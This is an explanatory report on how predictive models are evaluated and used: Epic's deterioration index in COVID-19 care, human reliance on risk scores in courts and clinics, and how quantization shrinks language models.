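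Epic (2020) announced in May that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and that a study at six health systems had found it effective. Parkview Health, one of the users, reported that 75 per cent of patients with scores in the middle zone eventually went to intensive care. In more than 40 per cent of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the score had been high more than three hours earlier. Mark Pierce, a senior doctor there, said that in such times "you really do the best you can with the numbers you have".

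Those figures were encouraging but hard to interpret. The 75 per cent figure means little unless we know what share of all COVID-19 patients went to intensive care, and the ventilator figure could be accurate even if more than half of the cases had no such early warning.

Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, ran the first published independent test of the index. They reviewed 392 COVID-19 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between March and May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. The hospital had been calculating the index since 2018 without showing it to clinicians, so the scores could not have influenced treatment. This makes the test cleaner than one in a hospital where clinicians were already acting on the scores.

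Singh and colleagues measured how well the index ranked patients using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The index had an AUC of 0.79, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

To identify high-risk patients, the researchers chose a cut-off of 68.8. The index flagged 14 per cent of patients, and 74 per cent of those deteriorated, typically a day later. But it flagged only 39 per cent of all the patients who deteriorated, or about 40 of the 103, so not being flagged was little reassurance. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the cut-off after seeing how different values performed on the same patients.

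### Where the reuse held up

*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) compared the index's performance at the same hospital on stays from 2019 and on the stays of COVID-19 patients in 2020. This comparison was needed because an AUC of 0.79 alone does not show whether the new disease had made the index perform worse.

| | Patients in 2019 | COVID-19 patients in 2020 |
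|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 21,740 | 607 |
| Stays in which the patient deteriorated | 4.2% | 20.6% |
| AUC for the whole stay | 0.803 | 0.802 |

Judged by its highest score from each stay, the index ranked COVID-19 patients almost exactly as well as other patients. When Cummings and colleagues judged every score separately, it did slightly better on the COVID-19 patients, with an AUC of 0.803 against 0.763. A likely reason is that many of its inputs, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, also matter in COVID-19.

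The comparison has limits. The COVID-19 group was small, so its AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.76 to 0.85. The two groups had slightly different definitions of deterioration, because the hospital was delivering intensive care outside its usual wards. The study also covers some of the same months at the same hospital as Singh and colleagues' test, and the two teams overlap, so it is not an independent confirmation. However, the researchers had little reason to favour Epic's index, since they were presenting a competing model of their own, PICTURE, which beat it in both groups.

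The AUC barely changed, but the base rate was almost five times as high. At a cut-off of 64.8, the index flagged 45 per cent of the COVID-19 patients who deteriorated and 8 per cent of those who did not. Because a fifth of the patients deteriorated, 58 per cent of those flagged were true cases. If the index had flagged the 2019 patients at the same two rates, only about 19 per cent of those flagged would have been true cases. The higher base rate made the alarms more reliable, but staff who learned to trust them on a COVID-19 ward could be misled when they went back to an ordinary one.

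Evidence of harm from this reuse is indirect. Singh and colleagues counted patients whom the index would have missed, but nobody in Michigan was relying on it at the time. Hospitals elsewhere were using it in conflicting ways and with very different cut-offs. Cut-offs can reasonably differ somewhat depending on whether a hospital has spare intensive-care beds, but the published AUC doesn't help hospitals choose one. Staff may also be unable to do anything useful with a correct warning. Singh and colleagues recommended linking specific treatments to specific scores and then checking whether patients did better.

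### One score, two decisions

Crowded hospitals also considered using low scores to identify patients who were unlikely to get worse, so that staff could move them to a field hospital or send them home. Singh and colleagues tested this on the 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated. For these patients the AUC fell to 0.65.

Part of the fall probably occurred because the researchers had excluded patients who went home or deteriorated in the first two days, which removed many of the easiest patients to classify. The outcome to be predicted had also changed. Epic designed the index to make predictions 12 to 38 hours ahead, but a doctor deciding whether to move a patient to a field hospital needs to know how the rest of the illness will go.

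Of the patients whose score stayed at or below 37.9 for the first 48 hours, 10 per cent went on to deteriorate, compared with 19 per cent of the whole group. Patients with low scores therefore had roughly half the average risk. That might be good enough for deciding whom to check on less often in the same ward, but it is much less reassuring when moving someone to a place without intensive care, where a missed case could be fatal. Singh and colleagues concluded that the index might help to identify a small group for transfer, but that doctors should not base the decision on it alone.

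At the same hospital and for the same disease, the score's results were fairly encouraging for one decision and poor for another. A hospital that had seen only the AUC of 0.79 might have taken it as support for using the score for both.

### The index since 2020

Researchers have since tested the index on many more patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 542,983 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own tests at three sites. The review advises caution about the COVID-19 results because those studies included only COVID-19 patients. That restriction limits what the results show about hospital patients in general, but it is appropriate for judging how the index worked on COVID-19 patients.

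Results varied widely around the pooled figure. One study from 2024 found an AUC of only 0.72, and the review attributes 97 per cent of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. The share of alarms that were correct varied much more than the AUC did. In another 2024 study, by Edelson and colleagues, a cut-off of 41 identified half of the patients who deteriorated, but only 6 per cent of the alarms were correct. Raising the cut-off to 54 increased that to 14 per cent, still far below the 74 per cent in Michigan's first COVID-19 patients. Different cut-offs and outcome definitions explain some of the gap, and the much lower base rate of deterioration among ordinary patients probably explains much of the rest.

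Epic had not designed its score to predict respiratory decline in COVID-19 patients. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* (2023) presented an alternative for these patients that builds on Epic's score.

The index did not always perform well when used as intended either. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than five million scores from 13,737 adults in a range of hospital settings. Individual scores distinguished acceptably between patients who were about to deteriorate and those who were not, but the index distinguished poorly between them over whole hospital stays. It also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. In Michigan, Singh and colleagues had found no sign that the index performed differently for Black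 patients, though they had too few patients to rule it out.

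## How do people misread or misapply a model's output?

A hospital can use a deterioration score on the right patients for the right purpose and still gain nothing from it, because the benefit depends on how a nurse interprets the score and what the nurse does next. Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for treating a test of the model, its inputs and its labels as a test of the whole system, which includes the nurse.

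### Trusting too much, or only when it suits

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) draws on earlier research to distinguish two errors that come from automation bias, or trusting an automated system too much. In an omission error, people fail to notice that the system has gone wrong. For example, a nurse may not check on a patient because no alarm has sounded. In a commission error, people follow the system without considering information that contradicts it.

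Confirmation bias, in which people follow a score because it agrees with what they already believed, is hard to detect from ordinary records. When a bank employee refuses a loan that the model scored as high risk, nobody can tell whether the score persuaded her or she would have refused anyway. Researchers need to know what people decide without the score, either from a separate group who never see it or from a first guess that each person makes before seeing it.

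People also override a model more readily in some kinds of cases than in others. This can be sensible if they have information the model lacks or a goal it doesn't account for, but it can also result from prejudice.

Another mistake is to read a relative score as a probability. Virginia's courts use a risk score for some offenders at sentencing, and Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, point out that it only ranks defendants. Judges get no figure for the chance of reoffending. Suppose 14 per cent of offenders are convicted of another felony within three years, and the rate is twice that, 28 per cent, among the tenth with the highest scores. A judge who takes "riskier than 90 per cent of offenders" to mean "90 per cent likely to reoffend" would overestimate the risk more than threefold.

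People can misread even a correct probability if they don't know how the outcome is defined. Among Virginia's nonviolent offenders, 12 to 16 per cent were convicted of a new felony within three years, but 33 to 40 per cent were charged with one.

### What judges did in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records from more than a million criminal cases. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 per cent of defendants. According to Green and Chen's summary of her findings, the rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back towards its old level. Stevenson also found that missed hearings and pretrial crime increased, and that the law had no effect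 on racial disparities once she allowed for regional trends.

Suresh and Guttag cite Kentucky as an example of deployment bias, because evaluating the tool in isolation had created unrealistic expectations. A well-known simulation cited by Stevenson and Doleac estimated that using an algorithm to decide pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without adding to the jail population. That estimate assumes that judges follow the algorithm's decisions, but Kentucky's judges mostly did not.

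In July 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise have faced jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the 25 per cent with the lowest risk to probation or another lighter sentence. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended "alternative punishment", which the judge was free to ignore.

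To test whether the recommendation affected sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were otherwise almost identical. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. So the score influenced sentencing, although fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it.

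Stevenson and Doleac then measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after 2002. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores balanced longer ones for people with high scores. If the score had helped judges pick out the riskiest people, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence of a fall. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

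Part of the explanation is that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. After judges began receiving the score, the chance of imprisonment for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. In the study's journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found by simulation that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

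Not all of these overrides should count as errors, because a judge who considers a young defendant less to blame may have understood the score. Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same high score.

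Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, yet sentences for rape became shorter on average after its introduction. Perhaps judges inferred that defendants without a raised maximum were less dangerous than they had assumed, though the tool gave them no probability to base this on. Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism if someone they had treated leniently reoffended.

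"Judges" is a simplification here. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. The function h, which turns a prediction into a decision, therefore depends on several people with different interests.

### Person, model, and both together

Court records can't show how well a judge would have predicted the same cases without a model. Green and Chen compared predictions made with and without one in an experiment with 554 members of the public, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a hearing or be rearrested before trial. Some also saw the prediction of a statistical model that was about as accurate as the tools courts use. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the outcomes were known.

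Participants earned more for better estimates. The score for each estimate was

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed a hearing or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30 per cent for someone who stays out of trouble thus scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen) reports a larger experiment from later in 2019, in which 1,156 people made the same kind of prediction and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. The average scores were as follows.

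| Task | Person alone | Person shown the model's prediction | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release, first experiment | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Pretrial release, second experiment | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| Loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

People did better with the model than without it every time, but still worse than the model alone. People alone also raised false alarms at the highest rate, and the model alone at the lowest. In the first experiment, if any estimate of 50 per cent or more counts as an alarm, the false positive rate was 17.7 per cent for people alone, 14.8 per cent for people with the model and 10.1 per cent for the model alone.

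These gaps look less impressive when compared with what a very crude rule would have scored. In the second experiment, 32.3 per cent of the defendants missed a hearing or were rearrested. Someone who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant would have scored 0.781, better than the participants who saw the model's predictions and not far behind the model. Giving the same answer for every borrower would have scored 0.806, again slightly better than participants with the model. The outcomes were hard to predict, and much of the variation in people's estimates was noise.

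Participants were also poor judges of when to trust the model. In the first experiment, the more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how it had performed on the cases they saw. They still relied on the model. On average, seeing its prediction moved estimates 61 per cent of the way from those of unaided participants to the model's prediction.

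When the model rated a defendant as riskier than unaided participants had, estimates moved 68 per cent of the way towards the model's for black defendants and 54 per cent for white ones. When it rated the defendant as less risky, race made almost no difference. This pattern would fit confirmation bias, with people accepting a higher risk rating more readily for defendants they already suspected, but the experiment can't establish that because it did not record each participant's prior opinion. Double counting is probably part of the cause. Participants tended to go above the model's estimate for people with more arrests and convictions, which the model had already taken into account, and black defendants had more of these on average.

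All of this concerns prediction, where a right answer exists. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ask whether a risk score might also make people care more about risk and less about other goals. If so, better predictions would not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on their experiments, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw the scores.

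### When the advice is wrong, and when it is right but unused

Researchers can test for automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while seeing predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately skewed, for example to diagnose pneumonia in older patients, lowered it by 11.3 points.

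The harm from a bad model was about four times the benefit from an ordinary one, so the clinicians could not be relied on to filter out the errors. This doesn't mean hospitals should avoid such models, because whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often they go wrong.

Chatbots can fail in the opposite way, when the model can give the right answer but its user doesn't end up with it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they normally would.

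When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the people without them. Some left out important symptoms. Others saw a relevant condition in the conversation but did not give it as their answer.

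The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones might ask better questions. But the models' medical knowledge was already very good, so more knowledge alone would not have closed the gap. In Green and Chen's experiments, the model's prediction was a single number. A chatbot's user has to decide what to tell it and then find the important part of a long reply, which leaves more room for error.

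### Can a reviewer catch the model's mistakes?

The usual response to an imperfect model is to have a person check its output. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says this is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Human review is useful partly because the reviewer may have information the model lacks. For example, a judge may know that a defendant missed his last hearing because he was in hospital, which a count of missed hearings doesn't show. A person can also recognise an odd case and explain a decision to the people it affects. If people and models make different mistakes, each could in principle correct the other.

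Whether this works depends on two rates. Let a be the model's accuracy, u the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right, and v the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The accuracy of the two together is

a × (1 − v) + (1 − a) × u

which is higher than a only when

u / v > a / (1 − a)

If a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects 40 of its 100 mistakes but overturns 5 per cent of its correct outputs makes the results less accurate, because she adds 45 new mistakes. To improve on this model, she has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a right one, and that ratio rises with the model's accuracy. A reviewer who catches the few disastrous errors may still be useful, even if she adds some minor ones.

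*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for both rates. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions said to come from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. By the formula, they would be more accurate than the system alone only if it was right less than about 72 per cent of the time. For the least experienced, who scored 79.7 and 19.8 per cent, the limit is about 49 per cent. Both limits assume that radiologists would treat a more accurate system in the same way, but they might learn to overrule it less.

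In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies ask. He adds that the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because a human reviewer offers false reassurance. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review and democratic approval.

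The evidence supports Green's criticism of policies that assume oversight will work, but it is a weaker argument against oversight in general. Participants in the prediction experiments had almost no information that the model did not have, apart from the defendant's race and gender, so they had little chance to add anything. A judge who has heard from both lawyers has more information. A court would have to measure whether judges use it well enough to offset their mistakes.

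### Do better interfaces help?

People may oversee models badly because of how the output is presented. Green and Chen tested this in their second experiment by comparing four designs with a plain display of the model's prediction.

People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. This raised the average score from 0.774 to 0.782 for pretrial release and from 0.802 to 0.813 for loans. Part of the gain came from practice, since even their first estimates, made before they saw the prediction for that case, were better than those of people who never saw the model. The improvement was small, similar to the gain from using a model about 1 per cent better.

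With this design, the racial difference in how strongly people followed upward predictions also seemed to fall by 81.5 per cent. Some of that fall may come from how it was measured, because Green and Chen compared these participants with their own first estimates and everyone else with a group average. However, the racial difference in how far people departed from the model's estimate, which was measured without this problem, fell by 73.9 per cent.

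Neither filling in the model's prediction as the default answer nor explaining which features had raised or lowered it made a significant difference to accuracy. With explanations, people relied more on the better predictions for loans but more on the worse ones for pretrial release. Jabbour and colleagues also found no clear benefit from images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model. The skewed model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without these images and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

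Participants made worse predictions when they were told the true outcome after each case, with an average score of 0.751 compared with 0.779 for the plain display. The feedback was always yes or no, and many participants responded by giving more estimates of 0 or 100 per cent. Training that showed how often people with a 30 per cent risk actually reoffend might work better, but Green and Chen did not test it.

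Incentives may matter as much as what the screen shows. In Virginia, judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But the risk score only widened the range of sentences that complied, so judges could ignore a recommendation for diversion without explaining why. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can bring about reform unless judges face some real consequence for departing from them. Such a consequence would also discourage judges from overriding the score when it is wrong.

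### Experts and laypeople

Expertise seems to protect only partly against wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of those cases wrong. Only a handful of the 27 radiologists were in the most experienced group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

For risk scores the comparison is less direct, because none of these studies gave judges and laypeople the same cases. Green and Chen warn that judges may not behave like their participants. The field evidence suggests at least one difference. Laypeople gave the model more weight than their own judgement, while judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected most of the recommendations for leniency. The judges had more information and different goals, and they risked their reputations if someone they released committed a crime, whereas online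 volunteers risked part of a two-dollar bonus.

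## What does quantization do to a model?

Quantization changes a model's weights, which stayed the same when the judges, clinicians and volunteers described above misread or overruled their models. It stores each weight in fewer bits, usually to save memory. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, but about 15 GB at 4.5 bits. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model that would otherwise need a data-centre chip can then run on a single consumer graphics card or a laptop.

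A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computer reads weights from memory for each token, so smaller weights also make the model faster. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) measured 1.7 to 3.7 times the throughput of 16-bit models for their quantized models.

### One rounding by hand

A model does most of its work by multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Take a sum with only four weights, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, and inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 3. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, and this example uses the integers from −7 to 7. The quantizing program picks a scale s that makes the largest weight fit, here 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. It then stores each weight w as the integer

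q = round(w / s)

and when the model runs, the software uses s × q in place of w.

| Original weight | Stored integer | Restored weight | Input | Original product | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | 2 | −0.66 | −0.60 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.12 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | | **0.28** | **0.20** |

Suppose this sum is the model's score for one possible next word, and another word scores 0.25. The original model outputs the first word, but the 4-bit version outputs the second. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127 and the scale shrinks to about 0.0055. The sum is then about 0.276, so the 8-bit version outputs the first word, as the original does.

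If quantization errors are spread evenly across one step of the grid, their variance is the square of the step divided by 12 (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

Most of the error in the example came from the smallest weight. Rounding 0.04 down to 0 took 0.12 off the sum because that weight's input was 3. Rounding −0.33 to −0.30 added 0.06, which cancelled half of that. Real sums have thousands of terms, so much more of the error cancels, but a model also has dozens of layers, and each passes its errors on to the next. Whether the final answer changes depends on how far the model's first choice was ahead of the alternatives.

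### Outliers and groups

If an outlier of 7.0 replaces the 0.70, the scale becomes 1.0 and the other three weights all round to 0. The sum should be 6.58, but the build gives 7.0.

The usual remedy is to split the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale. If the outlier is in a different group from the other three weights, their scale can be 0.33 ÷ 7, or about 0.047, and the error in the sum falls from 0.42 to about 0.04.

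Smaller groups therefore tend to give better results, but every group's scale takes up space. A common format has groups of 64 weights, each with two 16-bit constants, which comes to

(64 × 4 + 2 × 16) / 64 = 4.5 bits per weight

With groups of 32, the total is 5.0. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) lists the same two figures for builds made with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers.

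The second constant is an offset, which lets the grid start at the group's lowest weight instead of being centred on zero. Helcig and colleagues give the example of weights that run from −0.8 to 1.2. A grid centred on zero has to cover −1.2 to 1.2, so its steps are 1.2 times as wide as they need to be. The error variance grows with the square of the step width, so it is 44 per cent higher than with an offset.

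### Activations and the cache

Weights stay fixed after training, so software can round them in advance. Activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, differ for every input. To quantize them, the software must either calculate their scale while the model runs or use a scale estimated beforehand from sample texts.

Quantizing only the weights saves memory, but the computer generally still does the arithmetic at about 16 bits. If the weights and activations both have 4 bits, it can multiply the 4-bit numbers directly. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have circuits for this, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). W4A16 is shorthand for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means both have 4 bits.

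The third thing to quantize is the key-value cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text. If a model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 25 GB at 16 bits. That is more than the 15 GB for the 4.5-bit weights above. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve its size.

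So two "4-bit" systems can differ in what they round. Kurt cites research on multi-step reasoning in which the conclusions depended on whether the weights, activations or cache were quantized.

### Choosing how to round

The worked example uses round-to-nearest, which needs only the weights. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used alternatives, also need sample texts, called calibration data, to determine which rounding errors matter most.

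GPTQ tries to preserve each layer's output rather than the individual weights. *QuantForge* (2026) gives the quantity it minimises as

(1/n) × ‖X(W − Ŵ)ᵀ‖²

where X holds n calibration inputs, W the original weights and Ŵ the rounded ones. The double bars mean that one squares all the resulting errors and adds them up. After rounding a weight, GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error.

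In the four-weight example, GPTQ might start with 0.04, which has the largest input. Rounding it to 0 takes 0.12 off the sum, so GPTQ raises the other three weights to 0.72, −0.29 and 0.14 to restore the total. It then rounds −0.29 to −0.30 and raises the remaining two to 0.73 and 0.15. Finally, it rounds 0.73 to 0.70 and raises the last weight to 0.18, which rounds to 0.20. That is a poor rounding of the original 0.12 on its own, but the sum is now 0.30, only 0.02 too high, and the first word beats its rival again.

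The adjustment suits the inputs used for calibration. If the inputs were 1, 1, 3 and 1 instead, the original sum would be 0.77. Round-to-nearest would give 0.70 and the GPTQ weights 1.00, a much larger error. Real calibration uses far more data (128 passages of 2,048 tokens in *QuantForge*), which makes such errors less likely, but the choice of text may still matter. *GSQ* (2026) presents another method that uses calibration data. The paper tests it by reducing Kimi-K2.5 to 2 bits, using sample texts that were mostly mathematics and code. The 2-bit model did about as well as the original on mathematics and coding tests but worse on the graduate science questions in GPQA. The drop was smaller when a more varied set of texts was used on a newer model, Kimi-K2.6, though the change of model could explain some of the improvement.

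AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, scales up the weights that are multiplied by large inputs before rounding them, and scales down those inputs by the same factor. In the example, multiplying 0.04 by 2.5 gives 0.10, which the grid can store exactly. Its input falls from 3 to 1.2, so the product is still 0.12. The sum is then 0.32, with half the error of plain rounding.

All three methods can produce the same kind of file. Kaya used each one to quantize two small chat models to 4.5 bits per weight, then measured how much probability each quantized build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the typical probability per token fell by about 13 per cent with round-to-nearest and 8 per cent with AWQ. With GPTQ it fell by a factor of about 11,000, and Kaya excluded that build as a failed conversion. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probability fell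 by 3 to 4 per cent with all three methods. A user could not have identified the failed build from its file format or bits per weight.

### llama.cpp and 4-bit floating point

Many people who run models at home use llama.cpp, a free program with its own file format, GGUF. According to *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026), the llama.cpp engine also powers the popular applications Ollama, LM Studio and Jan.

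Among the older llama.cpp formats, Q4_0 stores each block of 32 weights with one scale, and Q4_1 adds an offset. The newer "K-quants" divide 256 weights into eight blocks of 32 and save space by quantizing the blocks' scales and offsets. In the 4-bit version, Q4_K, each scale and offset takes 6 bits, and all 256 weights share two 16-bit constants. Q4_K averages 4.5 bits per weight, the same as the 4.5-bit format described earlier, but its groups are half the size. The "I-quants" replace each small group of weights, usually eight, with the number of an entry in a list of predefined patterns.

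Volunteers developed most of these formats by discussing and testing them on the software site GitHub. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that nobody fully explained the design decisions behind the K-quants. The program has also taken ideas from GPTQ and AWQ. For instance, it can use sample texts to choose scales that protect the weights with the largest inputs. As a result, two people can make different builds with the same label from the same original.

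MXFP4 and NVFP4 use floating-point numbers instead of evenly spaced integers. Before scaling, a weight can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. The steps are finer near zero, where most weights lie. MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. The scale must be a power of two. For the four weights in the example, it would be 0.125, which gives a sum of 0.31. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, stores one scale for every 16 weights and allows scales between the powers of two. A scale of about 0.117 brings the sum to 0.29, almost the original value. NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per weight, plus a little for one overall scale for each table of weights.

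Four weights are too few to rank the methods, but larger tests also favour NVFP4. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) found an average accuracy gap of 10 per cent between MXFP4 and NVFP4. Adding two techniques to MXFP4 cut the gap to less than 1 per cent, so much of the difference comes from how people apply the format.

### Labels and measured size

The number in a build's name can be well below the number of bits it stores per weight. In 2026 Ferrara measured the builds of two models for a study of how they respond to stereotypes.

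| Label | Qwen3.6-27B, measured bits per weight | Gemma-4-31B, measured bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.51 | 8.51 |
| 6-bit | 7.63 | 7.17 |
| 4-bit | 5.24 | 4.90 |
| 3-bit | 4.31 | 4.01 |
| 2-bit | 2.79 | 2.22 |

The "3-bit" builds thus store more than 4 bits per weight. Scales and offsets account for some of the excess, but most of it arises because programs keep the parts of a model that are most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. In the 2-bit Qwen build, the largest group of weights uses 2.13 bits per weight, the attention weights (which relate tokens to one another) use 3.55, and the final layer uses 4.53. A few small components stay at 32 bits. The file combines eight types of quantization.

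Someone comparing studies might read that "3-bit" models behave well and choose a build that really has about 3 bits per weight, although the evidence came from builds with more than 4. Ferrara therefore reports every result by measured size.

The approximate averages for bits per weight in technical descriptions can be too low. Kurt gives about 3.5 bits for the Q3_K_M format, but also reports that it made the Llama-3.1-8B file 75 per cent smaller than the 16-bit version, which is 4.0 bits per weight. For Q4_K_M, Kurt gives about 4.5 bits, but Kaya's builds averaged 5.0. Kaya used smaller models, in which the table that turns tokens into numbers often stays at higher precision and makes up a larger share of the weights.

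Multiplying a model file's size in bytes by 8 and dividing by the number of weights gives a rough average of the bits per weight. A 14.5 GB file for a 27-billion-weight model averages about 4.3 bits per weight, whatever its name. The result doesn't show how those bits are distributed, or whether the software will also round the activations or the cache.

### When the original has 4 bits

All the methods above round a model after training. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt to the rounding errors. *InfiX-V1* (2026) explains the procedure. At each step, the software calculates the model's output with rounded weights, then works out how to adjust each weight. Changing a weight from 0.120 to 0.121 makes no difference to the output if both round to 0.10, so the weight would appear to have no effect. The software therefore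 ignores the rounding when it computes the adjustment.

Developers now release several large open models in low precision. Most are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts hold most of the weights, so developers usually quantize those and leave the more sensitive parts unquantized. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, and InfiX-V1 is quantized the same way. InfoQ (2025) reports that 4-bit integer expert weights make Kimi K2 Thinking generate text about twice as fast. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes models with 4-bit floating-point experts. It had already released DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit precision in 2024.

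Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has MXFP4 weights in its experts and 8-bit activations. On the page where its developer, Moonshot AI, published the model, users quoted a technical report that describes quantization-aware training from fine-tuning onwards, which comes after the main phase of training. They were answering someone who had asked when a 16-bit version would appear, and they were only partly right to say that there was none because Moonshot had trained the model in MXFP4 from the start.

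For such models, "the original" has to mean the low-precision release. A user could convert Kimi K3's MXFP4 weights to 16 bits without rounding, but the file would be much larger and contain the same values. If the developer tested the low-precision release, people who run it unchanged are using the model that was tested rather than a rounded copy.

The gap returns when someone converts the model again. NVIDIA offers an NVFP4 version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained with 8-bit activations. NVFP4 can represent much the same weights, but *QATFactory* (2026) explains that the format normally reduces activations to 4 bits as well. The 2-bit version of Kimi-K2.5 in *GSQ* was also made from a 4-bit original, so its results show only the effect of going from 4 bits to 2.

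Training can also produce a low-precision model that is no longer a copy of the original. Bonsai-27B has about 1.1 bits per weight, and its developer, Prism ML, trained it starting from Qwen3.6-27B. Ferrara found that only a small fraction of its 1-bit weights match those that rounding Qwen directly would produce. Differences between the two models therefore reflect the further training as well as the lower precision.

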